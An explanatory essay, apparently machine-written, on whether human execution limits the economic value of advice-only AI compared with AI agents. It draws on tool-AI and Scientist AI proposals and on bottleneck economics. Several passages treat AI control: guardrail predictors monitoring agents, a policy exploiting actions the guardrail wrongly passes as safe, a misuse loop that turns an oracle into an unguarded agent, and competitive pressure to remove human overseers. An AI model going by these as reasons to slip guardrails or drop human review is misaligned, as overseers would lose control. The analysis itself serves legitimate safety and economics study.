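# Human execution as a limit on the economic value of advice-only AI

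## Advice-only AI and the argument that human action limits its value

Advice-only AI answers questions, explains, predicts or recommends, while people decide what to do and carry out every action. For example, a route planner on a phone estimates the traffic on possible roads and displays the fastest way to the airport, but the driver decides whether to follow that route and does the driving. An AI agent, by contrast, takes actions itself to complete a task, such as running code, sending messages, placing orders or driving a car.

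Some researchers who worry about losing control of very capable AI have proposed building systems that only advise. They argue that such systems could deliver much of the benefit of AI at far less risk. Critics reply that if people must do all the acting, human time and skill limit the economic value of the advice, and that organisations that let AI act will outcompete those that do not.

In this debate, execution means carrying out a decision, whether at a keyboard or by hand. Judgement means deciding which goals, questions and options matter, and how to weigh the outcomes. The gain from autonomy is the extra output from letting an AI act as well as advise, without changing what it knows. Critics of advice-only AI expect this gain to be large because they think execution is the main shortage. The main reply is that judgement and information are scarcer than execution in high-value work.

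### Proposals for AI that does not act

The term "tool AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two programs, a tool and an agent, that each calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas the agent executes the action. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers can separate calculation from execution in most software, so they can stop at the summary. A general AI that ran this way could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

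He also took up the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of rivals. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security against such people. That answer applies to a reckless race for supremacy, but not to the more mundane case of a firm that lets software send its invoices because clerks are slow.

Two years later, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom placed question-answering systems in a wider classification, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. Bostrom noted that anyone who meant to confine a genie closely might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of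 actions. He also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others, so their ultimate capabilities do not differ. But an oracle can emulate a sovereign only if someone carries out its answers, and the equivalence does not account for how long that takes.

The guide's author discussed this cost in a note on oversight. An AI that must wait for approval needs a person available to give it. If the person checks in once a day and the AI does a vast number of tasks in between, the cost is probably small. If the person has to understand every internal decision, the work could become very slow. Even costs that are small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe might leave closely overseen AIs unable to compete with more autonomous ones.

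The current form of the idea is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain the world from observations without acting in it. One component generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions by inference from those theories. Both explicitly estimate their own uncertainty. Human scientists could use the system to speed up research, including research into building smarter AI more safely. Developers could also use it as a guardrail on AI agents, where it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk were too high. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, now directs research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the design.

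Human labour limits the predictor's value far more in research than in its use as a guardrail. As a guardrail, the predictor screens the actions of a software agent that does the work itself, so the predictor becomes more valuable as other software takes more actions.

Karnofsky and Bengio care chiefly about whether an AI has goals of its own, while the economic objection concerns only whether it acts. A system can have one of these properties without the other. A program with no goals in any interesting sense can reorder printer paper when stocks run low, and developers could confine a system with dangerous hidden goals to answering questions.

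### Gwern's economic argument

The essayist Gwern wrote one of the fullest statements of the objection. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the slowest remaining step comes to dominate, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, which buys and sells in fractions of a second. No improvement in the algorithm can then make its decisions more than twice as fast.
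2. The better the AI, therefore, the more an organisation gains by removing the person, even if the replacement is worse in many respects and better only in speed or cost.
3. People also add errors. As the AI improves they lose the ability to check its choices, and eventually they correct less than they spoil.
4. Customers want results, and advice is only a substitute. A traveller wants to be at the destination without doing any driving.
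5. Competition, in markets and in war, penalises whoever goes without these advantages.
6. Users will therefore systematically prefer agents to advice-only AI, unless the agents are considerably worse.

The argument's first premise is arithmetic, and its force depends on what share of the total time human action takes. High-frequency trading suits the argument unusually well because tiny delays decide who profits. But a company choosing where to build a factory loses little if its directors take a day to consider the advice.

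Gwern supports the premise about errors partly with evidence from "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to the program but still helped it win by picking among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank largely to preparing openings. This history is a fair warning against keeping people in a process as a formality. But chess has fixed rules and one agreed goal, and both players see the whole board, so a person cannot supply any fact about the situation that the program lacks. Gwern's other example, aviation, is weaker. He says that human error causes most airline accidents, and he doubts that pilots still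 add to safety. But the human share of accidents would rise as equipment grew more reliable, even if pilots kept preventing crashes.

Gwern accepts that regulation, odd situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. He gives no general estimate of the value lost by limiting AI to advice. He also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent because it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. This second argument does not depend on the cost of human labour.

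### Bengio's change of emphasis in 2026

Bengio has since accepted part of the objection. On April 16, 2026, he recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin, a host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice. In a summary of the episode, Wiblin said the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had until recently been that the world wants agents, and Scientist AI is not one. In the interview, Bengio said that he had talked a great deal about predictors that could serve as safe oracles, and that his way of communicating this "could have been better", since the world is demanding and building agents with goals.

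Bengio's plan now has two stages. The predictor first serves as a guardrail on other companies' agents, and later becomes the basis of an agent itself. To make that change, a developer can ask an honest predictor for the probability that an action will both achieve the user's goal and satisfy a safety goal. Asking this about many possible actions and favouring those that score well yields a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do. The danger is that a capable policy will find actions that the guardrail wrongly passes as safe. To prevent this, Bengio proposes training both in the same neural network, so that training never pushes the policy into areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

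In 2025 he and his co-authors had described much the same conversion as a form of misuse. They warned in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that bad actors could obtain an unguarded agent by asking the system what to do to reach some goal and feeding back the observations that followed each action. A year later, the research programme included a guarded version of that loop.

Bengio still recommended non-agentic AI, a design that does not act, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, an invited talk for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning. He gave monitoring untrusted agents as an example of its use, and named the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the forces behind the rise of agents. That summer, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argued in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their training method is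 very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if certain assumptions about the training hold. This formal work covers only the predictor, and any agency comes from separate, auditable code around it. The guarantees "do not preclude" using the predictor inside an agent, but they do not by themselves show that the resulting agent is safe.

The concession is limited evidence for the economic argument. Bengio described companies competing so fiercely that any company that put safety first would expect to be unable to keep up. Firms in that position will take a small advantage as readily as a large one, so their demand for agents does not show how large the gain from autonomy is.

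### Between the advice and the result

To estimate that gain, it helps to separate four things that people do after receiving advice. Suppose an AI recommends that a small manufacturer switch to a cheaper steel supplier. Someone first checks whether the prices are current and whether this grade of steel suits the product. Someone then decides whether the saving is worth leaving a supplier who has delivered on time for twenty years. Digital execution comes next, which here means cancelling one contract, placing an order and updating the accounts. Physical execution comes last, when staff unload the steel and adjust the machines.

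Bengio and his colleagues call the range of actions open to an AI its "affordances." An agent with only software affordances can take over the digital part of the work directly, but the firm still needs people or robots to unload the steel. The agent can take over checking and deciding only if the firm gives them up. If a manager insists on approving every order, both of those delays remain and the agent saves only the time spent typing.

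Some answers are easy for people to check however hard they were to find, a point Gwern takes from Bostrom. Checking others takes as much expertise as the original work. Gwern mentions that the people OpenAI paid to rate its language models' answers easily fell for text that was fluent but wrong. Users who trust a system tend to check it less, which saves time but weakens the protection that keeping a person involved was meant to provide.

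Some delays would slow an agent as much as they slow a person. In one of Gwern's examples of advice-only AI, the system sorts chemical structures into likely and unlikely drugs, and doctors run the trials. Letting the system order the trials itself would not make patients respond to a drug any sooner. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this kind of research with mathematics. Mathematicians can often verify a candidate solution at negligible cost as soon as a program generates it, while in biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

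The absolute limit on what advice can achieve is a poor measure of what people lose by forbidding AI to act. Suppose a drug project takes 100 weeks, with 10 spent on analysis, 20 on digital work such as drafting protocols and filing forms, and 70 waiting for a trial to finish. A perfect adviser that did the analysis instantly would cut the project only to 90 weeks. An agent that also did the digital work instantly would cut it to 70. Autonomy would therefore save a further 20 weeks, enough to complete about 29 per cent more such projects in the same time. If the project instead had no trial and 90 weeks of digital work, it would still take 90 weeks with the adviser but almost no time with the agent.

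A comparison between advice-only AI and AI that can act has to hold the AI's knowledge fixed. If a firm replaces last year's chatbot with this year's agent and output rises, part of the rise may come from a better model that would also have given better advice.

### Outputs on the border

Some outputs leave people almost nothing to execute. A user who wants a mathematical proof only has to read the finished proof or run it through a proof-checking program. A script, or short program, is nearly as complete because a person only has to run it. Both count as the work of advice-only AI as long as a person decides whether to use them. If other software runs each script as it arrives, without a person deciding each time, the whole system is an agent, even though the model is the same.

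A commenter on a forum post of the summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrated this difficulty with an example from chess. The commenter argued that anyone could train a model to classify chess moves by quality, and that it becomes an agent only because someone labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". The objection counts against any sharp line between safe predictors and dangerous agents, but the economic question depends only on whether a person has to do something between the model's output and the move on the board.

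The person who acts on the AI's advice may contribute very little. A user who runs every script without reading it, then pastes the result back to get the next one, is manually completing the loop of actions and observations that Bengio and his co-authors described. Navigation apps produce a milder version of this. Gwern describes drivers as becoming "appendages" of the software, and those who follow it without thinking let it choose the route while they still do all the driving.

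The gain from letting an AI act on its own depends heavily on how much of the job its output completes. A written proof needs no further action, so autonomy adds almost nothing. For a single script, autonomy saves the few seconds someone needs to start it, though those seconds add up if the work takes thousands of runs and each result determines the next run. The gain is much larger for rebooking a cancelled trip, because the airline's reply changes which hotel makes sense, the hotel's reply changes the car hire, and advice goes out of date before the traveller can act on it.

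## What bottleneck formulas imply when people do all the acting

A few short formulas estimate the gain from autonomy. In these formulas, human action can be a bottleneck, a step that limits total output however much the other steps improve. The estimate depends on each kind of work's share of the job and on how well one kind can substitute for another.

### Amdahl's law and the trading example

Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and let p be the fraction of that time that goes on steps a machine can speed up. If the machine makes those steps k times as fast, they take p/k, while the other steps still take 1 − p. The whole job becomes faster by a factor of

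1 / (1 − p + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − p). This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl.

In the trading example from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a human overseer causes half the delay. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the overseer and one for the algorithm. An algorithm ten times as fast cuts the total to 1.1 seconds, so the system decides 1.8 times as fast. An algorithm a hundred times as fast cuts the total to 1.01 seconds, which makes the system 1.98 times as fast, just short of the limit of 2 set by the overseer's one second.

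Removing the overseer, by contrast, yields a larger speedup as the algorithm improves, even though the overseer has not become any slower. With the original algorithm, it cuts the total time from two seconds to one, which doubles the speed. With an algorithm 100 times as fast, it cuts the time from 1.01 seconds to 0.01, which makes the system 101 times as fast. In this example, when the algorithm is k times as fast as the original, removing the overseer makes the system k + 1 times as fast.

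Gwern slightly misstated the law when he wrote that eliminating a step that takes only 10 per cent of the time or resources can increase output by no more than 10 per cent. The correct limit is 11 per cent, because the job now takes 0.9 of the time and 1/0.9 is 1.11. The error is small for a small step but grows quickly with the step's share of the time. Eliminating a step that takes half the time adds 100 per cent to output, as Gwern's own trading example correctly implies, and eliminating one that takes 90 per cent adds 900 per cent. The dispute over AI agents is mostly about large steps, where the percentage gain in output is much larger than the percentage of time saved.

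### Splitting a job into three shares

To compare an adviser with an agent, we can divide the time a job takes into three shares. The first, a, is work that advice can speed up, such as analysis. The second, e, is work that only an agent could take over, such as sending letters and placing orders. Neither can reduce the remaining share, r = 1 − a − e, which for a software agent includes physical work, waiting, and any decision that people keep for themselves. If AI can do its part of the job instantly, advice multiplies output by 1/(1 − a), and an agent with the same knowledge multiplies it by 1/(1 − a − e).

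In a hypothetical insurance office, staff spend 30 per cent of their time working out what claims are worth (a = 0.3) and 50 per cent on forms, letters and payments (e = 0.5). They spend the other 20 per cent visiting damaged houses and on decisions that the managers refuse to delegate. Perfect advice multiplies the office's output by 1.43, and an agent multiplies it by 5. A hypothetical physiotherapist spends 10 per cent of the week planning treatment (a = 0.1), 5 per cent on bookings and records (e = 0.05), and the rest treating patients. Here perfect advice multiplies output by 1.11, and an agent multiplies it by 1.18.

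Dividing the agent's factor by the adviser's gives the gain from autonomy, which simplifies to 1 + e/r. The share a drops out, so once the advice is instant, the proportional gain depends only on the ratio of the work an agent could take over to the work that would remain. The insurance office would produce 3.5 times as much with an agent as with an adviser, and the physiotherapist only 1.06 times as much. The 100-week drug project has 20 weeks of digital work and a 70-week trial, so the ratio is 20/70, which gives the 29 per cent gain.

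The largest estimated gains are also the most sensitive to errors in the share of work an agent can do. If an agent could do half of the office work assumed to be beyond it, its limit would double from 5 to 10, while the limit for advice would stay at 1.43. In the physiotherapist's week, an error of the same size, ten percentage points, would raise the agent's limit only from 1.18 to 1.33.

Real systems do not work instantly, and the advantage of an agent over advice is smaller when AI is slower. If AI makes its part of the insurance work only three times as fast, the office's output rises by a factor of 1.25 with advice and 2.14 with an agent. The agent then yields about 1.7 times as much output as advice, compared with 3.5 times if AI worked instantly. An agent's advantage should therefore look modest while AI is slow or clumsy and grow as AI improves, even if nothing about the office changes.

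Reviewing the AI's work also takes time. If the office spends a further 10 per cent of its original time on checks, the limit for advice falls to 1.25. The limit for an agent falls to 3.33 with the same checks but stays at 5 without them. A firm that switched from a reviewed adviser to an unreviewed agent would quadruple its output, but part of that gain would come from dropping the review, which the firm could also have done with the adviser.

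An agent's advantage over an adviser also depends on whether a firm measures elapsed time or staff time. Measured in weeks until the drug project ends, an agent beats an adviser by 29 per cent. If the company pays no one while the trial runs, its only staff costs are the 10 weeks of analysis and 20 weeks of digital work. The adviser cuts those 30 paid weeks to 20, and an ideal agent cuts them to zero. The same agent is therefore worth far more to a company that cannot find enough staff than to one racing for a patent, which cares mostly about the finish date.

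Amdahl's law holds the job fixed, so it is a poor measure of advice that changes what people do. If an AI correctly warns that the drug will fail, the company avoids the whole trial, but the formula would count only the 10 weeks of analysis.

### When more of one task can make up for less of another

The law also assumes that a job always needs the same steps in the same proportions. Firms often have more room than that. A delivery company with free route planning can plan each round more carefully and drive fewer miles, so planning partly makes up for driving. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, and a common way to build it into a model is the constant-elasticity production function:

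Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and αᵢ is that task's weight. As σ approaches zero, the tasks combine like ingredients in a strict recipe, where extra flour is useless without extra eggs. When σ is below one, the tasks are complements, so more of one helps but can never fully replace another. When σ is one or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage in the others.

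Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and that those tasks account for a share s of total costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens to output. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so the term for an unlimited task falls to zero. Only the other tasks then hold output down. If those tasks get no more labour than before, output rises to at most

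(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

times its old level. Essential tasks that hold down the whole in this way are "weak links".

If the people who used to do the free tasks can move, the limit is higher. Suppose all the tasks need equal amounts of labour and everyone can do all of them equally well. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour. Multiplying the limit above by this factor gives

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

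Jones and Tonetti get the same exponent when they study how labour productivity rises as people concentrate on fewer tasks. When s and σ are both 0.5, output can double if people divide their time as before, and can quadruple if they move the freed time to the remaining tasks.

Amdahl's law is a special case of this second formula. As σ approaches zero, the limit with moving labour becomes 1/(1 − s), the same as the limit for eliminating a share s of the time. Without moving labour, the limit becomes 1, so even cutting the time for those tasks to zero adds nothing. Applying the law therefore assumes that whoever finishes the analysis early can start on the paperwork. That is reasonable for a self-employed consultant who does both, but less so for a hospital where AI reads the scans, because a radiologist with a free afternoon cannot stand in for a theatre nurse.

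In the formulas, s equals a for an adviser and a + e for an agent. The gain from autonomy is then (1 + e/r) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ) if people stay put, or 1/(1 − σ) if they move. The table shows the result for the insurance office and the physiotherapist, assuming costs divide in the same way as time.

| Assumption | Insurance office | Physiotherapist |
|---|---|---|
| Amdahl's law | 3.50 | 1.06 |
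| σ = 0.3, people's time stays put | 1.71 | 1.02 |
| σ = 0.3, freed time moves | 5.99 | 1.09 |
| σ = 0.5, people's time stays put | 3.50 | 1.06 |
| σ = 0.5, freed time moves | 12.25 | 1.12 |

The choice of formula hardly matters for the physiotherapist, because an agent can take over so little of the work. For the insurance office, the gain ranges from 71 per cent to more than twelvefold depending on the formula, even though the AI's capabilities stay the same.

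### Infinite software

In the best-known use of these formulas, Jones (2026) asked in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* what would happen if the United States had infinite software today. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP), and he concluded that Americans would be "just 2% richer". Programs already move vast amounts of data almost for nothing, but people would still have to build houses and drive lorries.

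Jones explained the figure with the rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. The rule is a good approximation for small shares when σ is 0.5, but not at other values. Jones and Tonetti put the gain at 0.7 per cent for a σ of 0.25 and at 6 per cent for 0.75. At 0.3, the value they use in most of their work, the gain is about 0.9 per cent. All of these gains are small for an infinite supply of a task.

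But the example covers only what software does now. An AI agent would add little if it only supplied more of the same programs, but its advocates expect it to take over work that people do, which would increase s. Jones and Tonetti also consider this case. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they suppose that AI makes half of that work, all the cognitive tasks, infinitely productive. With s at one third and σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 per cent, which they round down to 18.

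Small changes in the set-up produce quite different answers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, gives 19 per cent as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs. Half of all inputs is more than half of labour, and replacing that much yields 19 per cent only if σ is about 0.2. The assumption that displaced workers stay idle affects the result more. If they all moved to the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, with the stock of machines unchanged, the gain in Jones and Tonetti's example would rise from 19 to about 48 per cent.

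That example describes an AI that can do cognitive work from start to finish, including sending the messages and entering the data. Suppose advice could cover only half of that work. The formula then gives a gain of 8 per cent from advice and 19 per cent from an agent, again assuming that labour does not move. The economy with agents would be about 10 per cent larger than the economy with advisers. For a large country this is an enormous amount of money, but it is far smaller than the fivefold jump in the insurance office, because much of the work in an economy is more like physiotherapy.

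The limit becomes much looser when very little human work is left. If AI did 95 per cent of everything for free, output at a σ of 0.3 could rise to only 3.6 times its original level with people's time fixed, but to 72 times if everyone moved to the last 5 per cent. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include sitting up with a confused dementia patient and rewiring an old building. Reaching the higher figure would depend on whether people such as former accountants could be trained to do this work, which the elasticity does not measure.

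### When one bad step spoils the rest

People can hold back a process by making mistakes as well as by taking time, and some products lose most of their value if a single step goes wrong. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models such production by multiplying together the quality of each task. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

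Kremer defined a worker's quality at a task, q, as the average fraction of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or a guaranteed loss of 5 per cent of its value. For a fixed number of tasks and a fixed amount of capital, expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. A firm cannot make up for poor quality by adding people. For example, it cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

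If a product depends on ten tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, it keeps only 35 per cent of its possible value, because ten 0.9s multiplied together make 0.35. If an AI's advice raises five of the tasks to 0.99, the product keeps 56 per cent. Perfect advice on those five could raise this only to 59 per cent, because the quality of the other five would still reduce the value by 41 per cent. If people do the other five, human execution limits the value of the advice here too, even though nobody is short of time.

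Advice can also improve the other five tasks if it saves the worker time to do them more carefully. Their quality might rise to 0.95, which would bring output to 0.74, slightly more than double the original. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, call this the "focus" mechanism. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, so when a machine takes over some of them, the others get more attention. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and so has more for a difficult negotiation.

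The size of the effect is an assumption. Without evidence, I have no way to choose 0.95 over 0.91, and a worker who spends the saved time checking the AI's answers would gain no focus.

The mechanism also raises the standard an agent must meet. Suppose an agent could do the other five tasks at a quality of 0.9, as well as people did them before the AI arrived. Handing them over would cut output from 0.74 to 0.56, because people with more time now do them at 0.95. In Kremer's model, however, firms can repeat the whole process as often as they like, so automation could still produce more in total: two automated runs at 0.56 yield more than one careful run at 0.74. Repetition works for advertising slogans, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing, but not for space shuttles.

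Comparing people and machines one task at a time can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose machines take over five of the original ten tasks at a quality of 0.88, slightly worse than the worker's 0.9. If the freed time lets the worker raise the other five to 0.95, output rises from 0.35 to 0.41, even though the machine is worse at each task it takes over. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the return to automating others, and that firms may have to adopt several machines together even when the machines improve smoothly.

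They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. In the ten-task example, raising one human task from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 0.019 to output before the AI's advice and 0.031 afterwards, so good advice makes good execution worth more. This is welcome for the people who carry out the advice, but it also gives their employer a stronger reason to look for an agent that can do the same work.

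### Chains of AI steps

An adviser also takes up time that the other formulas leave out, because someone has to read each answer before the work can go on. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let an AI do it and review the result. If each attempt takes t minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes of their time on average.

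The AI can also pass its result straight to the next AI step without human review. A run of such steps that ends in a human review is a chain. The person spends time only on the last step, but every step has to succeed, so the expected time is t divided by the product of all the q's. This is the same kind of product as Kremer's, so a long chain of fairly reliable steps can be quite unreliable.

The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. An AI could do the three middle steps as a chain, and the data scientist would check only the draft. Having the AI fetch the data might make sense even when the data scientist is better at it, because doing it by hand would add another point where the work waits for a person.

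An advice-only AI loses this saving wherever a step in the middle is an action. For example, it can suggest a database query, but a person has to run it and bring back the result. It keeps the saving when the steps are all thinking or writing, since it can analyse a table and draft the report in a single answer. The loss from limiting AI to advice therefore depends on how often the work requires interacting with the outside world between thinking steps.

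The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. In one of the paper's examples, each step takes five minutes to do by hand and one minute to review. The AI always succeeds at the easy half of the steps but succeeds only a tenth of the time at the hard half, so people do the hard steps themselves. Ten steps take 50 minutes without AI. With AI, they take 30 minutes if easy and hard steps alternate, and 26 minutes if the five easy steps come first, because the AI can then do all five in a row and a person can review them together in one minute.

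If every AI answer needed a review, the job would take 30 minutes in either order. Chaining therefore saves four minutes, a gain of 15 per cent. However long the job becomes, the gain in this example never exceeds 20 per cent, because the hard steps take up most of the time. The gain reaches tenfold only when people have almost nothing else to do, as when all ten steps are easy and the job takes ten minutes with step-by-step review but one minute with a chain.

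The gain from chaining depends just as much on reliability. Suppose the AI succeeds at each of the ten steps 90 per cent of the time. Reviewing every step takes 11.1 minutes on average and a single chain takes 2.9, so chaining makes the work 3.9 times as fast. At 70 per cent, a single chain would fail so often that it would take 35 minutes. The best plan is then to use chains of two or three steps, which take 9.9 minutes in total, against 14.3 for reviewing every step. That makes the work only 1.4 times as fast. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect adoption to come in jumps, with little change until AI becomes reliable enough for a longer chain.

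These figures assume that checking the end of a long chain takes no more effort than checking a single step. That is generous, because a reader of the finished report may well need to ask where the data came from. If every extra step in a chain added half a minute to the review, the best arrangement at 90 per cent reliability would take 9.2 minutes, and the gain from chaining would shrink from 3.9 times to 1.2 times. The model also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.

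Reviewing AI output can save money even when it takes longer than doing the work without AI. In another of the paper's examples, a highly skilled worker does a step in five minutes at a wage of 5 per minute, for a total cost of 25. An AI succeeds at the step once in eight attempts, so a person needs eight minutes to get a good result. But that person needs so little skill that the wage is only 1 per minute, which lowers the cost to 8. Under Amdahl's law this would be a loss because the step takes longer, but the saving is a real benefit of AI that has no autonomy and whose work people review.

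One test of the chaining idea combined a US database of job tasks with Anthropic's records of how people use its AI. In the combined data, the steps AI did tended to sit next to each other, and AI did fewer of the steps in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered. AI was also more likely to do the same kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. These results match the model's predictions, but GPT supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, and part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Someone who has asked a chatbot to analyse a table will naturally ask it to write up the result too, even if they read the whole analysis first.

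### The shares and elasticities of real work

None of these formulas shows how real jobs divide. For σ, Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. A survey of these studies suggested an average of 0.3, and newer estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Because those estimates allow firms to automate more tasks over time, Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, and choose 0.3. They also point out that computers' share of business income in the United States fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent while computing power soared, as one would expect if computing and other work were complements.

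This is decent evidence that σ is below one for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't measure how well better analysis can make up for less paperwork getting done in an insurance office. For that office, with people's time fixed, the gain from autonomy rises from 1.7 times to almost 19 times when σ goes from 0.3 to 0.7.

The shares are even harder to pin down. Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the tasks in each industry and label which ones machines had taken over, decade by decade. Using those labels, they estimated that at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would have disappeared if American businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, even if the machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. That scenario partly resembles AI that only advises, but an adviser can move on to new kinds of advice. The results also depend heavily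 on the labels. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate of automation in ChatGPT's labels, their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

People who accept the same formula can therefore predict very different growth rates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, predicts economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because the blogger expects automation sooner.

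Gans recommends recording how long workers spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, along with the quality of the tasks that remain. These measurements would help, but even perfect records would not settle which hours belong to e and which to r, because that depends partly on what people are willing to hand over. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. An agent that runs the calculation on its own saves a few keystrokes but does not shorten the decision.

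## The case that judgement and information are scarcer than execution

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that when one choice commits a great deal of money and labour, a better choice is worth more than cheaper execution. A mining company that digs in the wrong valley, for example, loses the cost of the whole mine, however quickly its staff filed the permits. On this view, advice can deliver most of the value of AI even if people carry out every step.

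Some advice supplies information, which means knowledge of facts or probabilities that can change which option someone picks. An AI could help the company find out whether the valley holds copper, which is a matter of information, or decide whether the copper would justify damming a river, which is a matter of judgement. Either kind of help could be worth a great deal to the company, even if the AI only gave advice.

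### The value of a better choice

Suppose a company will build on one of two sites. One is worth 100 and the other nothing, but the directors don't know which, and carrying out the project costs 10. If they guess, the site's expected value is 50, or 40 after costs. An adviser that picks the right site 90 per cent of the time raises the expected value before costs by 40, to 90. A machine that doesn't help choose the site but cuts the cost of execution by 90 per cent saves 9.

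| What the company has | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| No AI | 40 |
| Cheaper execution only | 49 |
| Advice only | 80 |
| An agent with the adviser's knowledge | 89 |

Advice adds 40 here, more than four times as much as cheaper execution does. Autonomy adds 9 (the difference between the last two rows), or about 11 per cent of what the company would earn with advice alone.

Economists define the value of information as the expected payoff of the best choice with the information, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it. Let V be the difference in worth between the two options, q the chance of choosing the better one without advice, and q′ the chance with it. If execution costs c and a machine can save a fraction f of that, advice is worth more than cheaper execution when

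(q′ − q)V > fc

With the numbers above, the left side is 40 and the right side is 9. The ranking reverses if execution costs more than about 44 instead of 10, if the directors could already pick the right site more than 81 per cent of the time, or if the two sites differ in worth by less than 22.5.

The last of these conditions is easy to overlook. A large commitment makes advice valuable only if a wrong choice would waste much of it, because V measures the gap between the options and not their size. If the sites were worth 1,000 and 990, the same advice would add only 4, even though the company would be committing ten times as much.

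Accurate advice can also be worth nothing. Suppose the directors are already 95 per cent sure that the northern site is better, for reasons unconnected with the AI's evidence, and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. If it recommends the southern site, there is still a 68 per cent probability that the northern one is better. The directors should build there whatever the AI recommends, so the advice cannot improve their decision.

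The formula assumes that the company builds once. Suppose it has ten such pairs of sites available each year but only enough staff for one project. With an adviser, it earns 80 a year. If an agent lets the same staff handle all ten, the company earns 890, about eleven times as much, compared with a gain of 11 per cent when it builds only once. The reply to the bottleneck argument therefore works best for a company with plenty of staff and few good opportunities, while the critics of advice-only AI describe a company with more good opportunities than it can pursue.

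Slow execution can also cost a company more than the wages of the people doing it. If there is a one-in-five chance that a rival buys the chosen site while the company's staff are drawing up contracts, the company loses a further 18 on average, twice what the agent saves in direct costs. Some answers, however, need almost no execution. For example, after an AI helped find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, HAWK's designers only had to withdraw the proposal.

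### Tools that replace skill but need judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, turn the distinction between judgement and doing the work into a formal model. The title comes from Steve Jobs, who described computers as bicycles for the mind. In the model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds, as when a designer keeps refining a chair:

1. The worker spots a possible improvement with probability γ, which the paper calls opportunity judgement. If no improvement comes to mind, the work ends.
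2. The worker chooses how much effort, e, to put into the improvement. The chance of success, p, depends on effort, on the worker's implementation skill, s, and on the quality of the tool, θ.
3. A successful attempt is worth Δ, but only if the worker knows what to do with it, which has probability α. The paper calls this payoff judgement.

The expected net benefit of each improvement the worker attempts is

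M = p(se; θ)αΔ − c(e; θ)

where c is the cost of the effort. A better tool raises the chance of success, lowers the cost, or both. It also makes extra effort less rewarding, so people work less hard when they have it.

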